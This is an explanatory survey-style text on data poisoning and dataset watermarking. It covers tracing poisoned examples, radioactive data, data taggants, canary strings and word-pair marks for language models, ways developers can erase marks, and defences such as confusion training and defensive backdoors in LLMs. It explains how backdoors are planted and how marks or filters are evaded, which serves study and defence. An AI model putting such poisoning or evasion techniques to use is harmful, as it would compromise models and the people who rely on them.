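After a model has given a wrong answer, the defender can search more narrowly for the training examples that caused it. One way is to use the gradients described earlier for gradient matching. Let *g*ₜ be the gradient of the loss for the misread stop sign with the label "speed limit 50", and *g*ᵢ the gradient for training example *i* with its own label. The dot product *g*ₜ · *g*ᵢ measures how strongly one training step on that example pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The defender calculates this at several points during training, adds up the scores for each example, and ranks the examples by their totals.

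Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to neural networks in 2017, refine this by accounting for the curvature of the loss. They estimate how the model's answer would change if the developer removed an example and retrained. Neither method can distinguish poison from a clean example that pushed the model the wrong way, as a genuine photograph of a faded speed-limit sign may have done. An attack that spreads its effect over 500 pictures can also keep each one's score only slightly above those of clean pictures.

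Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, therefore tested groups of examples. Their method clusters the training examples by their effect on the model's parameters, then approximates retraining without each cluster. If the model is still just as likely to make the mistake, they set that cluster aside. They divide the rest and repeat until only the examples responsible for the mistake remain. The method recovered most of the poison in tests on both dirty-label and clean-label attacks. It works on clean-label attacks because it identifies poison by its effect on the model rather than its appearance.

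All of these methods need a failure to start from. Tran and colleagues point out that influence functions don't directly apply to backdoors because a backdoored model makes no unusual mistakes on typical test inputs. Chen and colleagues make the same objection to older filters that measure each example's effect on accuracy, because a developer without the trigger has no inputs that would show the effect. Once somebody has used a backdoor and the defender has saved the input, the defender can trace the failure back to the training data and try the trigger on other inputs to confirm the result.

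A targeted attack may cause only one failure, which the defender can't easily tell from an ordinary error, especially if clean models sometimes misread the target photograph too. The defender can check by retraining the model several times without the suspect examples, and several times without an equal number of randomly chosen examples from the same class. If the mistake disappears only in the first group, the suspect examples probably caused it. Retraining this many times is practical for a road-sign classifier but not for a large language model. The test also requires the exact input, and a car's computer may have deleted the photograph before anyone investigates why the car drove past a stop sign.

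## How can a mark in the data be read back from the trained model?

A mark in training data leaves a trace in the model only if learning the mark helps the model fit the data. The trace is convincing evidence only if the owner chose the mark at random, which lets anyone calculate how often a model that wasn't trained on the marked data would show the same trace. Methods that meet both conditions have given very small p-values in tests where the owner marked 1 percent of the pictures or fewer. Marks in text also work, but they must either be repeated many times or appear in a fairly large share of the fine-tuning data.

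### Why an ordinary watermark disappears

An ordinary image watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels that lets its owner recognise copies of the picture. Suppose the publisher of the road-sign data adds the same pattern to a tenth of the photographs, whatever they show. In the simple classifier described earlier, every marked speed-limit sign raises the pattern's weight in the score for "speed limit 50", and every marked stop sign lowers it. These changes roughly cancel out, so the finished classifier has almost no trace of the pattern. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) say in *Radioactive data* that ordinary watermarking fails here because a mark that doesn't help to predict the label is lost in training.

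To survive training, a mark therefore has to be tied to a label. It also has to withstand the random cropping and resizing that developers apply to pictures, which easily disrupt a fixed pattern of pixels. Finally, it has to affect features that other networks also learn, because the owner doesn't know which network the developer will train.

### A random direction for each class

Sablayrolles and colleagues' method is named after the radioactive tracers that doctors use to follow a substance through the body. The owner starts with a trained network of their own, called the marking network, and draws a random direction *u* for each class. This is a list of numbers as long as the network's representation of a picture, scaled to length 1. The owner then changes each picture *x* that is to carry the mark into a similar picture *x*′ that minimises

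−(*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)) · *u* + λ₁‖*x*′ − *x*‖ + λ₂‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)‖

where *f* gives the representation. The first term falls as the representation moves in the direction *u*. The other two keep the pixels and the representation close to the original, and there is also a fixed limit on how far any pixel can change. The owner averages the result over random crops so that the mark survives them. All labels stay correct.

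A classifier's last layer has a list of weights *w* for each class, and a picture's score for that class is the dot product of *w* with the picture's representation. Training changes *w* partly by adding multiples of the representations of that class's pictures. Each marked picture adds a little of *u*, so *w* shifts towards *u*.

To test a suspect model, the owner computes the cosine of the angle between *u* and *w*. If the model never saw the marked data, *u* is just a random direction that has nothing to do with *w*. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to a right angle. With *d* dimensions their cosine averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, and the probability that it is at least τ, for a positive τ, is

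*p* = ½ [1 − *I*(τ²; ½, (*d* − 1)/2)]

where *I* is the regularised incomplete beta function, which standard statistics software can compute. ResNet-18's representation has 512 numbers, so the standard deviation is about 0.044. A cosine of 0.15 is 3.4 standard deviations from zero, and *p* is about 0.0003.

The formula printed in the paper is *I* alone, which is the probability that the cosine lies between −τ and τ and would give 0.9994 in this example. The paper's reported p-values get smaller as the mark gets stronger, so this is probably only a misprint, but anyone who reuses the formula would need to correct it.

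The owner gets one p-value per class and combines them by Fisher's method, which sums −2 ln *p* over the classes and compares the total with a known distribution. Ten p-values of 0.1, for example, combine to about 0.0008. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so even weak evidence in each can add up to strong evidence. *SoK*, a survey of dataset auditing (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), describes later tests in which the method was less effective on datasets with few classes or few pictures per class.

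A developer who trains a network from scratch gets a different representation, so *w* can't be compared with *u* directly. The owner therefore passes some unmarked pictures through both the suspect network and the marking network, and fits a linear map from the first representation to the second. Once *w* has been mapped, the owner can compare it with *u* as before. The p-value stays valid because the owner drew *u* at random, without reference to the suspect model or the map.

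When Sablayrolles and colleagues marked 1 percent of ImageNet and retrained only a network's last layer, using random crops, they detected the mark with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁸. The mark was harder to detect when they trained ResNet-18 from scratch. With random crops, the p-value was still below 0.0001, and accuracy on ordinary pictures didn't noticeably change. But when they trained on only the centre of each picture, the p-value was 0.22, so they couldn't detect the mark. They attribute the difference to many crops of the same picture looking varied to the network while all pointing towards the mark. When they marked 5 percent of the data, they detected the mark even with centre crops, with a p-value of about 0.00003.

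The mark could also be detected in networks of other designs. With 1 percent of the pictures marked using ResNet-18, the p-value was about 10⁻⁷ for ResNet-50 and 0.007 for VGG-16. Two ImageNet models trained without marked pictures had p-values of 0.15 and 0.51, as expected.

The main practical drawback is that the owner needs the suspect model's parameters, which companies that sell access to a model rarely publish. Without them, the owner can check whether the model's loss is lower on marked pictures than on unmarked ones, but this worked only when about 20 percent of the data was marked. The owner can also train a copy to imitate the suspect model's answers and test the copy. This gave a p-value of about 0.0009 with 2 percent of the data marked, but it requires the suspect model's full list of probabilities for each picture.

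### Backdoors as watermarks

A backdoor can serve as a mark that is tested through a model's answers alone. According to Du and colleagues, Li and colleagues were the first to use one this way, adding a small patch to training pictures and giving them wrong labels. To test a suspect model, they compared its answers to the same pictures with and without the patch. Later versions keep the labels correct, or make the model's answers to patched pictures scatter across classes instead of all going to one.

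A wrong-label watermark creates a vulnerability in every model trained on the data, including models whose developers have permission to use it. Anyone who learns the trigger can exploit the vulnerability. The scattered version was designed to reduce that danger, since nobody can use it to make a model give a particular answer.

The statistical problem is more serious for an owner who wants evidence. The usual test checks whether adding the patch changes the model's confidence by more than some threshold, and it assumes that a model not trained on the marked data would stay below that threshold. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Data Taggants*, object that nobody has proved this assumption or justified the choice of threshold. The assumption could easily be false. For example, a round white sticker might raise a classifier's confidence that an image shows a speed-limit sign because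 those signs are also round and white. The test could then produce a tiny p-value for a model that never used the owner's data, so the p-value would be meaningless as evidence.

Sablayrolles and colleagues blended a pattern of random noise into correctly labelled ImageNet pictures, and the trained model was more confident on pictures with the pattern in about 90 percent of cases. But any other noise pattern had the same effect, so they couldn't conclude that the model had learned theirs.

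Du and colleagues compared several kinds of watermark under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, with 10 percent of the pictures marked, detection was correct 97 percent of the time for a patch with wrong labels and 85 percent for a patch with correct labels. Methods that don't alter the dataset reached 72 to 82 percent. These accuracies come from an experiment, so they don't measure the chance of accusing an innocent developer in a particular case. With the wrong-label patch, the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 91 to about 83 percent. It fell by almost as much when only 1 percent of the pictures were marked, so something else in the training may have caused part of the loss.

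### Noise pictures with random labels

Bouaziz and colleagues replaced the trigger with a set of secret keys. Their method, data taggants, is named after the markers that manufacturers add to materials such as explosives to make them traceable. Each key is an image of random noise paired with a label drawn at random from the dataset's classes. A model that wasn't trained on the marked data should give that label only by chance.

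The owner alters ordinary, correctly labelled pictures by gradient matching, so that training on them has nearly the same effect as training on the unpublished noise pictures with their secret label. This is a targeted attack whose target is a noise picture, which nobody will ever need to classify.

The test counts a hit whenever the secret label is among the model's top *k* answers for a noise picture. If there are *C* classes, a random label has a chance of *q* = *k*/*C* of being among any *k* answers, whichever answers the model gives. With *K* keys, the probability of at least *h* hits is

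*p* = Σ (*K* choose *z*) *q*ᶻ (1 − *q*)ᴷ⁻ᶻ

summed from *z* = *h* to *K*. Suppose there are 10 keys and 1,000 classes, and the owner looks at the top 10 answers, so *q* is 0.01. An innocent model would usually get no hits. The chance of exactly 4 is 210 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99⁶, and adding the chances of 5 or more barely changes it, so for 4 hits *p* is about 0.000002.

The choice of keys in the experiments weakens this slightly. Bouaziz and colleagues made 20 keys and kept the 10 that gradient matching handled best, so the labels were no longer perfectly random. The effect can't be large, because a model that wasn't trained on the marked data can't have more hits among the 10 chosen keys than among all 20, and its chance of at least 4 hits in 20 is still only about 0.00004.

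Researchers altered 0.1 percent of ImageNet (roughly 1,300 pictures), changing no pixel by more than 16 out of 255. They then trained four vision transformers, a newer type of image network, on the marked dataset. When the owner and the developer used the same network design and the same random alterations of the training pictures, the models gave the secret label among their top ten answers for 87.5 percent of the keys. Combining the four models gives a p-value of around 10⁻⁶⁰. An owner would normally have only one suspect model, for which 9 hits out of 10 keys gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁷, which is still very strong evidence. Accuracy was 64.2 percent with or without the mark. The mark was undetectable when only 0.01 percent of the data was altered.

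The results were much worse when the owner guessed wrong about the developer's training. With the same network design but different alterations during training, the hit rate fell to 32.5 percent. When the owner prepared the mark on ResNet-18 and the developer trained a transformer of the same size as before, the rate was 10 percent, or one key in ten, a result an innocent model would produce about a tenth of the time. An owner could presumably do better by preparing the mark on several networks, as attackers do, but Bouaziz and colleagues leave transfer between designs to future work.

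Filters for poisoned data didn't single out the marked pictures. Deep k-NN flagged 7.7 percent of all the data and 6.9 percent of the marked pictures, slightly worse than picking at random. Activation clustering flagged about half of all the data, and a spectral filter flagged 10.8 percent of the data and 12.7 percent of the marked pictures. Bouaziz and colleagues also tried a general outlier detector, giving it a clean model and the list of marked classes, which a real developer wouldn't have. The 1,000 pictures it ranked most suspicious included at most about 1 percent of the marked ones.

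A clustering method that flags isolated points did worse than chance at finding the marked pictures, because many of them sat close together. A patient developer who looked through the clusters by hand might notice the faint patterns. SAGE might then find most of the rest, since it found nearly all the pictures made by gradient matching once it had two confirmed examples.

### Random strings in text

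For a language model, the simplest mark is a string of random characters. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024), the owner adds the same secret string to every document in a collection, perhaps in the code of a web page, where readers won't see it. To test a model, the owner measures its average loss on the string and on many other random strings of the same length. The p-value is the share of those other strings with a lower loss.

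Repeating the secret string lowers the model's loss on it, because models memorise repeated text much better than text they have seen once. In tests on small models trained on 100 million tokens, marking more than about 200 documents brought little further benefit. A longer string also makes the mark easier to detect, because average loss varies less between long random strings than between short ones. If the tokens vary independently, making the strings four times as long halves this spread, so the same gap between the secret string's loss and the typical loss is twice as many standard deviations.

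Adding clean text weakens these marks more than it weakened the backdoors that took 250 documents at any corpus size. Wei and colleagues kept 256 marked documents and added clean text around them. The trace grew steadily weaker in a model with 70 million parameters but was almost unaffected in one with 410 million. They cite earlier work in which a model's loss on a random string dropped each time the string appeared in a batch and slowly rose again in between. Because larger models learn more from each appearance, the mark stayed strong when the model grew along with the corpus.

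Wei and colleagues used BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, for a natural experiment at a larger scale. Its training data are mostly public and include many hashes that programmers had posted on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. Because a hash looks like a random string, they could test for each one as if somebody had planted it. Detection became reliable once a hash occurred more than about 90 times in the 341-billion-token corpus. One of the longest hashes, with 128 characters, was 10 standard deviations from the average after only 12 occurrences. Two others occurred many times but gave weak results because the repetitions were all in the same document.

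Wei and colleagues used "reliable" to mean two standard deviations, or a false positive rate below 5 percent. That threshold is too loose for accusing anyone. In the earlier example of 1,000 classifiers, 990 of them innocent, a 5 percent rate would produce about 50 false accusations. An owner would want a longer string or more copies to lower that rate.

Wei and colleagues also tried a mark that readers can't see. They replaced letters with Unicode characters that look identical, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin one, choosing the replacements at random for each word. This mark was about as strong as a random string of 20 tokens, but it got weaker when several owners used the method, because the model then learned many of the possible spellings.

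Meeus and colleagues proposed copyright traps in 2024. These are made-up passages repeated in a document so that a membership test can later check whether a model was trained on them. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) regard the traps as a use of canaries, but note in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that the proposal gives no bound on false positives. An owner could get such a bound by drawing each trap at random from a list of candidates and comparing the model's loss on it with the loss on the unused candidates.

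### Pairs of ordinary words

Random strings are easy to delete once someone notices them, and testing for them requires the probabilities a model gives to each token, which many commercial services don't provide. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) avoids both problems by changing which ordinary words appear together.

The owner lists several hundred fairly common words from the dataset and draws 250 random pairs of them as the key. A language model then finds texts that contain only one word of a pair, and adds the missing word or removes the one present if it can do so without changing the meaning. In one example, a question about which activity would protect the habitats of animals became one about which action by people on the planet would protect the habitats of wildlife. The model makes three passes over the texts, and in the first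 it made about one insertion and two removals per text.

To test a suspect model, the owner has it generate 20,000 short texts and calculates how strongly each pair of listed words is associated within the same text. The owner then subtracts the same figure for the original dataset to get the pair's excess. If the model didn't train on the marked data, the excess should pass a set threshold about as often for the secret pairs as for any others. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 pairs pass it. A random key of 250 pairs would contain 12.5 of these on average. If the secret key contains 25, the probability that a random key would contain at least that many is just under 0.001. This probability is calculated with the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing from a fixed collection without putting anything back.

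Huang and colleagues proved that this test controls false positives for any model that doesn't depend on the key, however strange its writing. The proof doesn't require independence among the word pairs or among the texts. Huang and colleagues also tested 1,000 random keys on each of two untouched models, and the share of false positives was generally at or below the stated rate.

They marked 1,000 questions from each of three standard tests and fine-tuned four open models on them. When the models trained only on these questions, 58 of 60 runs gave a p-value below 0.05, compared with 36 for TRACE, another method that needs only a model's answers. The researchers then mixed the questions from one test, ARC-Challenge, with thousands of unmarked research-paper abstracts. The table gives the median p-value over five keys for each marked share of the fine-tuning tokens.

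| Model | Marked text only | 3.3% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-3, 8 billion | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.014 |
| Gemma-2, 2 billion | 0.00004 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion | 0.00000003 | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.048 |

With a marked share of 3.3 percent, the median was below 0.05 for all four models. At 0.7 percent, it was below 0.05 only for the two larger models, and not by much. About half of the keys gave weaker results than these medians. The results come from fine-tuning with three passes over each text. Huang and colleagues didn't test pretraining, where the marked share would usually be far smaller.

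The marked questions could still be used to test models, which is necessary because one use of the method is to catch developers who train on the tests meant to measure their models. Across five models that had never trained on the marked ARC-Challenge questions, accuracy differed from that on the originals by an average of 0.4 percentage points, compared with about 5 points for Wei and colleagues' lookalike letters.

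### Why a random mark supports a p-value

An owner who never marked the data can still use a membership test, such as checking whether a model's loss on an article is suspiciously low. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a test can't prove a commercial model was trained on the article. To know the false positive rate, the owner would need the loss of the same model trained without the article. The owner can't train that model, because the developer keeps the data and training method secret and even one more training run costs too much.

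The most common substitute owners have tried is to compare the article with others published after the developer stopped collecting data, which the model can't have seen. But newer articles mention newer events, so they may be harder for a model to predict even if it never saw the older article either. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces this problem. It works only for material from around that date, though, and developers may have copied a particular website months or years earlier.

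Another idea is to compare the model's loss on a published text with its loss on drafts that the author kept private. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". In their example, a developer removes every excerpt of the books from the training data but keeps Wikipedia, reviews and fan pages. The model will still have a much lower loss on the published text than on the same text with "Leo Osborne" in it, because the name "Harry Potter" appears so often elsewhere on the web. The test would wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the books.

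A random canary solves the problem by putting the randomness in the mark instead of the model. If the model never saw the canary, the canary's rank among the possible strings is random, as with the publisher's 100 invented signs. With *N* possible strings, the probability that it is among the *k* with the lowest loss is at most *k*/*N*. The owner doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model or what else was in the data. If a newspaper puts a random nine-digit number in an article, *N* is a billion, and the newspaper can estimate the number's rank from a random sample of the others.

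This holds only if the choice of canary has no effect on the rest of the training data. Unlike a memorable fictional character, a hidden string of random characters meets this condition fairly well, because nobody has a reason to quote it or write about it.

The same argument covers the random directions in radioactive data, the random labels in data taggants and the random word pairs, but not every method that has a secret key. STAMP, for example, publishes one reworded version of a dataset, keeps others private, and tests whether the suspect model predicts the public version better. Random keys guide the rewording, but the test treats the individual questions as the random sample. The public version may happen to be worded in a way that many models predict well. When Huang and colleagues ran STAMP with a threshold of 5 percent on models that hadn't been trained on the dataset, it wrongly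 flagged them for up to 15.8 percent of the random sets of keys.

Zhang and colleagues accept one kind of proof that needs no mark, in which the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word from a short prompt. This would hardly ever happen by chance, but most texts in a large corpus appear too rarely for a model to memorise them.

Even a sound p-value is evidence only that the mark reached the model. The developer may have copied the text from a site that had reposted it, without visiting the owner's site. The imitation experiment with radioactive data also suggests that a model trained on another model's answers can inherit a mark, so its developer may never have had the dataset.

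### What weakens a mark

Developers often remove repeated text from a corpus before training, and this deduplication is a likely threat to random strings. If they only remove duplicate documents, a string at the end of 200 different articles survives. If they also remove repeated passages, the string may remain in one article or none, far fewer than the dozen occurrences that were enough for the best of BLOOM's hashes. Wei and colleagues assume that a developer's preprocessing leaves the strings in place, and they acknowledge that anyone who notices the marks can remove them. Word pairs should be safer because there is no repeated passage to delete.

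Rewording the text is the natural way to weaken word pairs. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the larger LLaMA model on marked questions after deleting 20 or 30 percent of the words at random. The p-value rose from 0.00002 to 0.008 on questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but barely changed on ARC-Challenge. Replacing words with synonyms left it at 0.002 or less on all three tests. These changes are mild compared with having another language model rewrite every text from scratch, which a developer could do. Huang and colleagues don't claim that their mark would survive that, and they cite a proof that no watermark can withstand arbitrary rewriting.

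For pictures, the corresponding step is purification, which changes the training pictures enough to disrupt any hidden pattern. In *Mendata*, Huang, Gong and Reiter (2023) start with a reference set of pictures, most of them unmarked, and make small changes to all the others until their representations are distributed like those of the reference set. They measure the difference by the Wasserstein distance, which can be thought of as the least work needed to reshape one pile of earth into another.

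One test of purification used radioactive data, with 10 percent of CIFAR-100 marked. At a threshold of 0.05, the owner detected the mark in all 20 models before purification and in between 2 and 10 afterwards, depending on the reference set. Twenty models trained without the marked data would produce one detection on average, so the mark had almost disappeared with the most effective reference set. A real accusation would need a stricter threshold, which would leave even fewer detections.

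The reference set didn't have to be very clean. When 92 percent of its pictures were unmarked, compared with 90 percent in the whole dataset, the owner detected the mark in only 4 to 10 of 20 models. Random noise was less effective. The owner detected the mark in 7 to 14 models, and accuracy was slightly lower than with purification. Purification itself reduced accuracy from 71 percent to between 67.5 and 69 percent, which a company competing on accuracy might not accept just to hide where its data came from.

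A developer can also interfere with the finished model instead of the data. Du and colleagues added a little random noise to the model's output probabilities. With 10 percent of CIFAR-10 marked, this cut correct detection of a clean-label patch from 85 to 56 percent but barely affected detection of a patch with wrong labels, leaving it at 95 percent. Further training on clean pictures lowered detection of the wrong-label patch from 97 to 86 percent. Training with strong privacy protection, which limits what a model can learn from any one example, reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures from 83 to about 50 percent, but Du and colleagues still detected the wrong-label patch more than 90 percent of the time.

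## Can a watermark or a defender's own poison reveal tampering?

A watermark can reveal tampering only if the tampering breaks it. Owners who want to recognise their data in a trained model design marks that survive changes, so an intact mark is poor evidence that the data is unchanged. Other marks break at the slightest edit, but they don't reveal poisoned examples that an attacker adds alongside the marked ones. Defenders have had more success with their own poison, which they use to separate the attacker's examples from the clean ones or to make the attacker's trigger useless.

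### Marks that survive and marks that break

A robust mark stays detectable after editing. Radioactive data, data taggants and secret word pairs are all meant to be robust. Finding such a mark in a model is evidence that the model was trained on the marked data, but not that the data reached the developer unaltered.

A fragile mark stops matching when anyone edits the data. For example, the publisher of the road-sign photographs could use a secret key to compute a code from each picture and hide it in the lowest bit of every pixel value, which changes the colours too little to see. If someone retouches the picture, the code no longer matches. An authentication tag is a similar code kept in a separate file, and nobody without the key can compute a valid one. Both also stop matching after harmless changes, such as saving the picture in a compressed format, and neither leaves a trace in a trained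 model.

The table shows what each kind of mark reveals about four kinds of tampering.

| What the attacker does | Robust mark | Fragile mark or tag |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a marked photograph | Usually survives, so the edit goes unnoticed | Fails for that photograph |
| Deletes a marked photograph | Stays in all the others | Passes for all the others, so only a list of the original files reveals the gap |
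| Replaces a marked photograph | Missing from the new one, which is suspicious only if every photograph had a mark | Fails, because the attacker can't compute a valid code |
| Adds poisoned photographs | Stays in all the originals | Passes for all the originals, and the new photographs have none |

The last row matters most, because an outsider can publish 250 poisoned documents without altering anyone else's. Every existing mark stays intact, so a model trained on the mixture can pass the owner's watermark test and still have a backdoor. A missing tag is a warning only if the developer refuses all untagged files. That rule could work for one publisher's 100,000 photographs, but it would exclude almost the whole web, because hardly any web page has a tag.

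### Poisoners who label their poison

Some people poison data for reasons they are willing to disclose. A company might publish photographs with faint changes that stop models from learning anything useful from them, and give paying customers a way to undo the changes. A customer who didn't know about the poison could waste a training run. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) therefore proposes that such poisoners add a watermark that lets anyone with the key recognise the poisoned pictures.

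The key is a list with one entry, +1 or −1, for each pixel value in a picture. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. At *q* chosen positions, the poisoner raises the value by a small amount ε if the key's entry is +1 and lowers it by ε if the entry is −1. To test a picture *x*, the user computes the inner product of the key ζ and the picture:

score = Σ ζᵢ*x*ᵢ

In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel out. Each marked value adds ε to the score, so the whole mark adds *q*ε. The user counts a picture as marked if its score is above a threshold.

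How long the mark has to be depends on how high an unmarked picture can score by chance. Suppose a third party adds the mark after somebody else has made the poison. The key then covers all *d* pixel values, and an unmarked picture scores below √((*d*/2) ln(1/ω)) with a probability of at least 1 − ω, where ω is a chosen error parameter. A marked picture scores above *q*ε minus that same amount, again with a probability of at least 1 − ω. The two ranges don't overlap if

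*q* > (1/ε) √(2*d* ln(1/ω))

A poisoner who makes the mark and the poison together can keep the poison away from the marked positions and use a key that covers only those. Chance then depends on *q* instead of *d*, and the condition becomes

*q* > (2/ε²) ln(1/ω)

For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, *d* is 3,072. If ε is 16/255 and ω is 0.05, a mark added after the poison needs about 2,160 marked values, and one made with the poison needs about 1,520. The mark added afterwards raises the score by 136, while an unmarked picture has at least a 95 percent chance of scoring below 68. In both cases, a marked picture is guaranteed only to outscore an unmarked one at least 90 percent of the time, because either score can fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

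These two conditions also assume a separate key for every picture, which is impractical for a large dataset. With one key for all pictures, the first condition requires twice as many values and the second requires (9/(2ε²)) ln(1/ω). In the example, these come to about 4,320 and 3,420 values, more than the picture has, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Larger pictures have enough values. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, and the stricter condition would require about 30,300.

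In experiments, far shorter marks were enough. The table shows results for the Narcissus backdoor on CIFAR-10, which succeeded 95 percent of the time without a mark. Detection is the probability that a marked picture scores higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Marked values | Added after the poison: detection | Added after: attack success | Made with the poison: detection | Made with: attack success |
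|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | 93% | 0.93 | 91% |
| 500 | 0.95 | 93% | 0.997 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 92% | 0.999 | 92% |
| 1,500 | 1.000 | 91% | 1.000 | 81% |
| 2,000 | 1.000 | 90% | 1.000 | 22% |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 90% | 1.000 | 10% |

A mark made with the poison is easier to detect, but it takes up positions that the poison needs. With a mark of 1,500 values, about the length the theory requires, the Narcissus backdoor was already weaker, and the success rate of another clean-label backdoor fell from 96 to 56 percent. A poisoner who wants both the mark and the backdoor to work would do better with 500 or 1,000 values.

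The mark is fairly robust. Flipping a picture moves the marked values away from their positions in the key, so the simple inner product can fail. However, a classifier trained with the key still recognised marked pictures after flips, colour changes and two kinds of automatic reconstruction. Purification with an image generator erased the mark, but it also reduced the Narcissus success rate to 17 percent. Zhu and colleagues argue that losing the mark doesn't matter once the poison no longer works, though their own results include a partial exception. When they blanked out the marked positions in pictures designed to be unlearnable, detection fell to chance, yet models trained on those pictures reached only 55 to 61 percent accuracy, compared with 95 percent on clean data. Someone who knew the positions could therefore remove the mark while keeping much of the poison's effect.

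The inner product also shows why a robust mark is bad at detecting tampering. Suppose the publisher marks 2,160 values in a clean road-sign picture of this size, and an attacker without the key then changes every value by up to 16/255. Because the key is random and independent of the attacker's changes, they typically move the score by 3.5 or less, compared with the 136 that the mark added, so the poisoned picture still passes the test.

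This scheme depends on the poisoner adding the mark, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden won't. When Zhu and colleagues marked clean pictures, the test detected those marks too, so it detects the mark rather than the poison. To prevent forged marks, the researchers suggest using a second key to compute an authentication tag from each picture and its number. The tag would expose an edited or replaced picture, but it doesn't cover the label, so an attacker could relabel a picture of a stop sign without invalidating the tag. To catch that, the publisher would need to include the label in the tag or check the whole release another way, such as with a hash.

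### Confusing the model on purpose

Activation clustering and similar filters rely on a model trained normally on the suspect data. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, argue that this wastes the defender's main advantage, which is that the attacker can't interfere once the defender has the data. The defender can therefore train any model that helps find the poison, even one that is useless for the original task.

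Their method, confusion training, poisons the suspect dataset a second time. It requires a small set of clean pictures, which the defender could take with their own camera. The procedure has three steps:

1. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, so that it learns the task and any backdoor.
2. They continue training on a mixture of suspect data and clean pictures with random wrong labels. They draw new wrong labels each time and give the mislabelled pictures most of the weight.
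3. They flag every training example whose label the network still predicts.

In the simple classifier described earlier, the mislabelled clean pictures have no stickers, so training on them scrambles the weights for other features, such as a red octagon, but leaves the sticker's weight unchanged. The network can no longer recognise a stop sign but still outputs "speed limit 50" when a picture contains the sticker. Because the wrong labels keep changing, the network can't memorise them. Because the random labels are never the true ones, it does worse than random guessing on clean pictures, which keeps false alarms low.

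Qi and colleagues repeat the process several times. After each round they keep only the suspect examples that the network fits best, so the share of poison rises. They also limit the search to classes that seem to contain poison.

With 2,000 clean pictures, the method found at least 96 percent of the poison in each of 11 backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged between 0.3 and 3.5 percent of clean pictures. On a dataset of German road signs, it found at least 94 percent of the poison in each of nine attacks and wrongly flagged at most 2.6 percent. These are averages over three runs.

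Two of the CIFAR-10 attacks were clean-label backdoors, and the method found all the poison in both. It also found all the poison from one of them, SIG, on the road signs. After filtering and retraining, these backdoors worked less than 1 percent of the time. By comparison, activation clustering found none of the poison in the other clean-label attack, and SPECTRE found 39 percent of SIG's poison on the road signs. Correct labels don't help an attacker here, because the network still has to learn the trigger, which the confusion pictures don't contain.

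The tests did not include Narcissus, which might be harder to detect this way. The mislabelled clean pictures contain the class features that its trigger imitates, so confusion training could erase part of the backdoor too. The tests also covered only backdoors, and a targeted attack has no trigger for the network to keep recognising.

The method also depends on the number of clean pictures it is given and the network design. When given only 250 clean pictures, it wrongly flagged up to 21 percent of clean CIFAR-10 pictures, and for one attack it found only 84 percent of the poison. It worked reliably with two network designs but often failed with two others, which Qi and colleagues think are harder to train.

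Confusion training gives the defender a list of suspicious pictures, but it doesn't prove there was an attack. On CIFAR-10 without any poison, it still flagged 2.2 percent of the pictures, or about 1,100. As with other filters, somebody would have to examine the flagged pictures to find out whether there was an attack.

### A backdoor that belongs to the defender

A defender can also leave the poison in the dataset and train a stronger backdoor that overrides it. *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor* (Wei, Zha and Wu, 2024) introduced this method for classifiers. The defender adds their own trigger to a small set of pictures and changes the labels of those pictures using a reversible rule. For road signs, the trigger could be a thick blue border, and the rule could move each label one place down a list, so that "stop" becomes "give way".

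When the model is in use, the car's software adds the border to every photograph and moves the model's answer one place back up the list. If a stop sign has the attacker's sticker on it, the photograph contains both triggers. The sticker pushes the model towards "speed limit 50" and the border pushes it towards "give way", which the software turns back into "stop". The border has a good chance of overriding the sticker because the defender's trigger doesn't have to be subtle.

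The reversible rule needs a fixed list of labels, so it doesn't suit a model that writes free text. *P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to language models. It adds a trigger prompt to between 20 and 30 percent of the fine-tuning examples. For classification, it gives these examples labels that the original data never used. For tasks where the model writes an answer, it puts a fixed prefix before the correct answer. Once the model is in use, the defender adds the prompt to every input and, in classification, accepts only the new labels.

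They tested six attacks on film reviews with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The poison rate was 2 percent for five attacks and 5 percent for the sixth. Every attack succeeded more than 99 percent of the time without a defence, and between 4 and 11 percent of the time with P2P. Some of the remaining successes are probably ordinary mistakes, since the protected models also misclassified about 4 percent of reviews without a trigger. On news articles, no attack succeeded more than 2 percent of the time, but on product reviews one still succeeded 20 percent of the time.

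P2P worked best on mathematics problems. It cut the success rate of each of five attacks on Qwen 3, another model with 8 billion parameters, from more than 90 percent to below 1 percent. Accuracy on ordinary problems rose or fell by less than four percentage points.

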